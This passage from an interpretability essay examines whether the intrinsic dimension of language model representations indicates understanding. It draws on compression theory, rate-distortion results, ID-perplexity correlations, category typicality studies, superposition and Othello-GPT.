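An experiment can also fix the number of dimensions and vary their content. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a linear subspace that carries conceptual information in a task where the model draws inferences from its prompt. Removing this subspace hurt performance far more than removing a random subspace of the same size, which had little effect even at 2,048 dimensions. Keeping only the conceptual subspace preserved nearly all performance in most layers, once it had enough dimensions.

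*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) also finds a gap between what a layer represents and what affects the model's behaviour. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states down into a dictionary of features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features that were active on some input kept rising, but the number that changed the model's behaviour when altered levelled off. The number of features that affected behaviour was 328 at the same relative depth in both the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

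Estimated ID counts variation whether or not later layers use it, so an intervention could raise or lower the ID just by adding or removing variation that those layers don't use.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A stronger test would train several copies of a language model on the same text and limit the ID of the middle layers in some of them. A small network could compress each hidden state to r numbers, and another could expand them back to full size. The expanded vector would have to replace the original one, because otherwise the residual stream would carry the discarded information past the bottleneck. Attention can also raise a token's dimension again by bringing in information from other positions, so the limit would have to apply at every layer where the ID peak normally forms.

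This kind of bottleneck allows the cloud to bend, whereas keeping only r linear directions could damage a curved cloud even if its ID is below r. Adding a little noise to the r numbers would stop the model from packing many features into one of them.

The restricted models would probably predict text less well, and that alone could lower their probe performance. A fair comparison would use unrestricted models from earlier in training that have the same surprisal. Other copies should have the same bottleneck outside the peak, to test whether restricting the middle layers has a different effect.

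The reverse test would train the middle layers on abstract content without constraining their dimension. The training task could be, for example, to classify whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. A control group would learn an equally hard surface task, such as counting words. The table shows the results that the simplest form of each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | If researchers limit the ID | If researchers train for abstraction |
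|---|---|---|
| High dimension makes abstraction possible | Syntactic and semantic probes do worse | ID need not rise if it is already high enough |
| Abstraction raises the dimension | Probes do as well as before | ID rises more than with the surface task |
| Training produces both separately | Probes do as well as before | ID changes no more than with the surface task |

The fine-tuned speech models come closest to the last column, but their results conflict. Training on brain recordings raised both semantic content and ID, while training on Llama's representations raised semantic content but not ID. Rudman and Eickhoff's penalty comes closest to the middle column, but they measured task scores, not what each layer represents.

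## Would a low dimension amount to understanding?

Understanding something often means replacing many details with the few factors that govern them. Someone who knows how a clock's three hands are geared together can work out all their positions from the time, so one number is enough to describe them. A low-dimensional representation also has few independent factors. If a model turns thousands of different texts into vectors that vary locally in only about ten ways, it may have found the few factors that matter.

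The philosophical half of this argument comes from Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019). He argues that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. He recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam. The student would have been lost if he had forgotten one step, whereas an experienced logician remembers the rules and the plan of the proof and can rebuild the rest. For Wilkenfeld, understanding consists in this ability rather than producing it.

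Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a case of such compression inside a transformer. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer model to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The model first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer new ones correctly too. It had learned to represent each number as an angle and to add numbers by adding their angles, at five different frequencies.

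The dimension is low here because of the principle the model learned. The sine and cosine at five frequencies give ten coordinates, but a single angle fixes all ten, so the numbers' vectors lie on a closed curve with an ID of 1. A model that only memorised could give each number an unrelated vector, and 113 such vectors can vary in up to 112 linearly independent directions.

However, the researchers inferred the principle by analysing the weights, not from the dimension. They then disabled the parts that add angles and, in a separate test, everything else. The compression was also in the weights. A training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers once the general method had formed.

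Wilkenfeld measures compression by minimum description length, which is the length of a general rule plus the length of the data when described with the rule's help. In a language model, the weights serve as the rule, and the surprisal of a text gives the second length. Hidden states are intermediate results, and their ID is neither length. Wilkenfeld also limits his account to people. He accepts that a computer could store a proof efficiently by exploiting patterns in its symbols, but doesn't count this as understanding.

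### Dimension and description length

ID does have an exact relation to description length, but to the description of a point and not of a rule. A d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 contains (1/e)^d small cubes with sides of length e. Saying which of them holds a given point therefore takes d log₂(1/e) bits. For a cloud of another size or shape, the cost at high precision is

bits ≈ d log₂(1/e) + c,

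where c is a constant that depends on the cloud. Halving the error e adds d bits, which is 10 bits at an ID of 10 and 30 bits at an ID of 30. ID is the rate at which the cost grows with precision.

Information theorists have known versions of this relation since at least 1959, when Alfréd Rényi defined the information dimension of a random quantity by how fast its entropy grows as the cells become smaller. *Entropy and Source Coding for Integer-Dimensional Singular Random Variables* (2015) treats what remains after subtracting this growth, c in the formula above, as an entropy in its own right.

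The theory of lossy compression leads to the same number. Let R(D) be the fewest bits that can describe the quantity with an average squared error of at most D. *On the Information Dimension of Stochastic Processes* (Geiger and Koch, 2017) defines the rate-distortion dimension as the limit of 2R(D)/(−log D) as D approaches zero. The factor of 2 appears because D is a squared error. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) cites a 1994 proof by Kawabata and Dembo that this dimension equals Rényi's.

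Dimension measures how fast the number of bits needed to specify a point grows as the allowed error shrinks, but it doesn't determine the total. If one cloud fills a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 1,000 and another fills a 30-dimensional cube with sides of 1, then with an error of 0.1, specifying a point takes 133 bits in the first cloud and 100 in the second. With an error of 0.01, it takes 166 and 199 bits, so the lower-dimensional cloud takes fewer bits only when the required precision is high enough.

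For language models, the text limits the number of bits needed to specify a hidden state. A deterministic model computes the state from the text, so anyone with the model can specify the state by specifying the text. If the average surprisal is 3 nats per token, a text of 20 tokens takes about 87 bits on average. Specifying a cell in a 30-dimensional cube takes that many bits when each side has only about seven divisions, and in a ten-dimensional cube when each side has about 400. Beyond that point, the number of bits needed to specify a hidden state can't keep growing by d with each halving of the error, so the formula applies to text representations only over a limited range of precision. Their true dimension is zero for the same reason.

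ID doesn't measure the length of the rules either. A straight line and a curve that winds through 10,000 memorised points both have an ID of 1. Two points are enough to describe the line, but describing the curve may take as much information as listing all the points.

### Do low dimension and good prediction go together?

Since low ID and low surprisal are different kinds of compression, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni tested whether they occur together. They ran OPT models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on 28 datasets, including tweets, news articles, French Wikipedia and computer code. For each dataset, they compared the highest ID in any layer with perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal. They then fine-tuned the models on 16 of the datasets to see whether low-dimensional text was easier to learn.

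Their main estimator, expected simplex skewness, builds triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts from neighbouring points. It compares the volume of each shape with the volume it would have if the edges from the centre were perpendicular. Random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions, so a larger ratio indicates a higher ID. The table shows the rank correlations between ID and three measures of perplexity, all significant at about the 1 per cent level.

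| Model | Before fine-tuning | Average during fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Datasets that a model predicts well tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension (ID). Vocabulary size probably doesn't explain this, because it correlated positively with ID but not with perplexity.

The fine-tuning results are weaker evidence than they look, because both of these measures are perplexities. A dataset whose perplexity falls from 100 to 50 counts as harder to learn than one whose perplexity falls from 12 to 10, although the model has learned much more from the former. The results in the last two columns may therefore partly repeat those in the first. Comparing ID with the size of the improvement would be a better test.

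The choice of datasets could also inflate all the correlations. Six of the 28 are altered versions of other datasets, in which the researchers shuffled the tokens, swapped each one for a fixed substitute or replaced them at random. These changes raised both the ID and the perplexity of the Wikipedia text. If the six altered datasets ranked highest on both measures and the other 22 showed no relationship, the expected rank correlation would still be about 0.5. For the 16 fine-tuning datasets, which include all six altered ones, the same assumption gives about 0.7. This is an extreme case, and shuffling raised the ID of the Wikipedia text only slightly. But these figures are close enough to the published ones that the correlations need recalculating on unaltered text alone.

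How well intrinsic dimension predicts perplexity also depends on the estimator. Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni found that estimators based on neighbours predicted perplexity best, while principal component analysis and Fisher separability predicted it worst.

Even if datasets with a lower ID are easier to predict, models with a lower ID may not be better at predicting. The larger OPT models had a similar or slightly higher ID on the same data, although larger models usually predict text better. In the later comparison of five models by Cheng and colleagues, the models that predicted better also tended to have a higher ID peak. A low ID may therefore indicate that a text is easy for a model to predict, but it doesn't indicate that the model is good at predicting, which matters here because understanding would have to be a property of the model.

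### Compression at the price of meaning

Good compression can also discard distinctions that understanding requires. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared the representations of more than 40 language models with data from three classic psychology studies of how people categorise things. The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and include ratings of how typical each item is of its category.

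Shani and colleagues first grouped the models' vectors into clusters. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models' scores at their best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large reached 0.60 with only 340 million parameters, and older word vectors, which don't depend on context, did almost as well as the larger models.

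The models were much worse at representing typicality. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, so we might expect the vector for "robin" to be closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" is. In most models, the correlation between this closeness and the human ratings was below 0.2. The layers whose clusters best matched the human categories tended to represent typicality worse than the input embeddings did.

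Compression risks discarding the differences between members of a category. If a model placed all birds at one point and all furniture at another, it would separate the two categories perfectly, and each cluster would have a dimension of zero. But the vectors would not show that robins are more typical birds than penguins, or that the two differ at all.

Shani and colleagues go further and conclude that language models compress more efficiently than people. They score a set of categories by

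L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to its category's centre),

where I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is, and β is set to 1. A lower score means a better balance between few bits and tight categories. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested.

That result is close to guaranteed because the researchers formed the clusters with k-means, which tries to minimize the squared distances that make up the second term of the score. The human categories were not designed to do this. The balance between the two terms also depends on an arbitrary scale, since doubling the length of every vector quadruples the second term and leaves the first unchanged.

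The findings on typicality don't depend on this score. A lower score also didn't predict better results on the MMLU test of knowledge (r = −0.20, not significant). The study shows that representations can match human categories fairly well while missing much of what people know about the members of those categories. It didn't measure ID, so it can't show that low-dimensional layers lose typicality.

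### Low dimension without understanding

A layer that gave the same vector for every text would have a dimension of zero and contain no information about the texts. Wilkenfeld's definition excludes this case, because a short description counts as understanding only if it can generate useful and accurate information. Anyone who infers understanding from low ID alone is applying only the requirement that the description be short. The first token's massive activation in real models is close to the zero-dimension case, since it is nearly the same whatever the text is about.

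ID also doesn't depend on which text each point belongs to. Suppose someone takes 10,000 hidden states from a good language model, one for each of 10,000 texts, and reassigns them to the texts at random. The points are the same, so every estimator returns the same ID at every scale. But the states are now unrelated to their assigned texts, and a probe trained on some of them would do no better than chance on the rest. Two representations can therefore have the same ID even if only one of them carries information about the texts.

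Understanding also involves how facts are connected, which a dimension doesn't record. *Compressing Graphs* proposes modeling the content of understanding as a compressible graph, to account for both its overall structure and its brevity.

A low ID doesn't even imply that a representation uses few factors in total. Beckmann and Queloz describe superposition, a working hypothesis that models store more features than a layer has neurons by giving the features almost perpendicular directions. This works because any one text involves only a few of the features. If each text used ten of 100,000 features in varying strengths, the states near a given text might vary in only ten ways, so the local dimension would be low. The model as a whole would still have 100,000 features to draw on, with about 10⁴³ possible sets of ten.

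Shuffled text is a more direct problem, because it had a lower ID than ordinary text in Cheng and colleagues' study. If low ID indicated understanding, the model would understand scrambled sentences better than meaningful ones. This counterexample is less secure than the others, because shuffling raised the maximum ID in the earlier study by Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni. But a measure that can rise or fall depending on how researchers cut and shuffle the texts is of little use for judging understanding.

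### The whole profile as one piece of evidence

A weaker claim is easier to defend, namely that the whole ID profile, combined with probes for content, is one piece of evidence for understanding among several. The counterexamples are much weaker against this combination, because a probe would recover no content from a constant layer or from randomly reassigned states, and shuffled text lacks the peak that ordinary text has.

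Unlike probes, the profile needs no labels and can show that a layer has changed in some important way before anyone knows what to test for.

OPT provides the best evidence that the ID peak and the probe results are connected. Both its peak and the changes in its probe results come later than in the other four models that Cheng and colleagues studied. If the curves looked similar only because many things change in the middle of a network, there would be no reason for them to shift together in OPT. But OPT is only one model, and slower use of context in its early layers could delay both the peak and the probes' success.

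The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often the pattern occurs in models that understand than in models that don't. Suppose, for illustration, that it occurred in 90 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. Finding it would then raise a probability of 50 per cent to only 60 per cent. Researchers have found a hump in most of the trained language models they have measured, including small and old ones, but not in Llama 2 7B, which is more capable than some models that have it. The profile and the probes also come from the same hidden states, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

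Interventions provide stronger evidence. Beckmann and Queloz discuss Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could use probes to decode the state of all 64 squares from its hidden states. When they changed the representation of a disc, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This shows that the model uses its representation of the board, which neither an ID profile nor a probe alone could show.

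Evidence from the same model suggests that averages can mislead us about understanding. Near the end of a game, the model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simpler shortcuts were enough. Beckmann and Queloz argue that such shortcuts exist alongside more principled methods in the same model, so the question is which of them it uses for a particular task. An ID profile pools thousands of texts, and the model may use different methods on different texts. To help answer the question with ID, researchers would have to measure the profile on texts from a single task and then change the features that probes find there.
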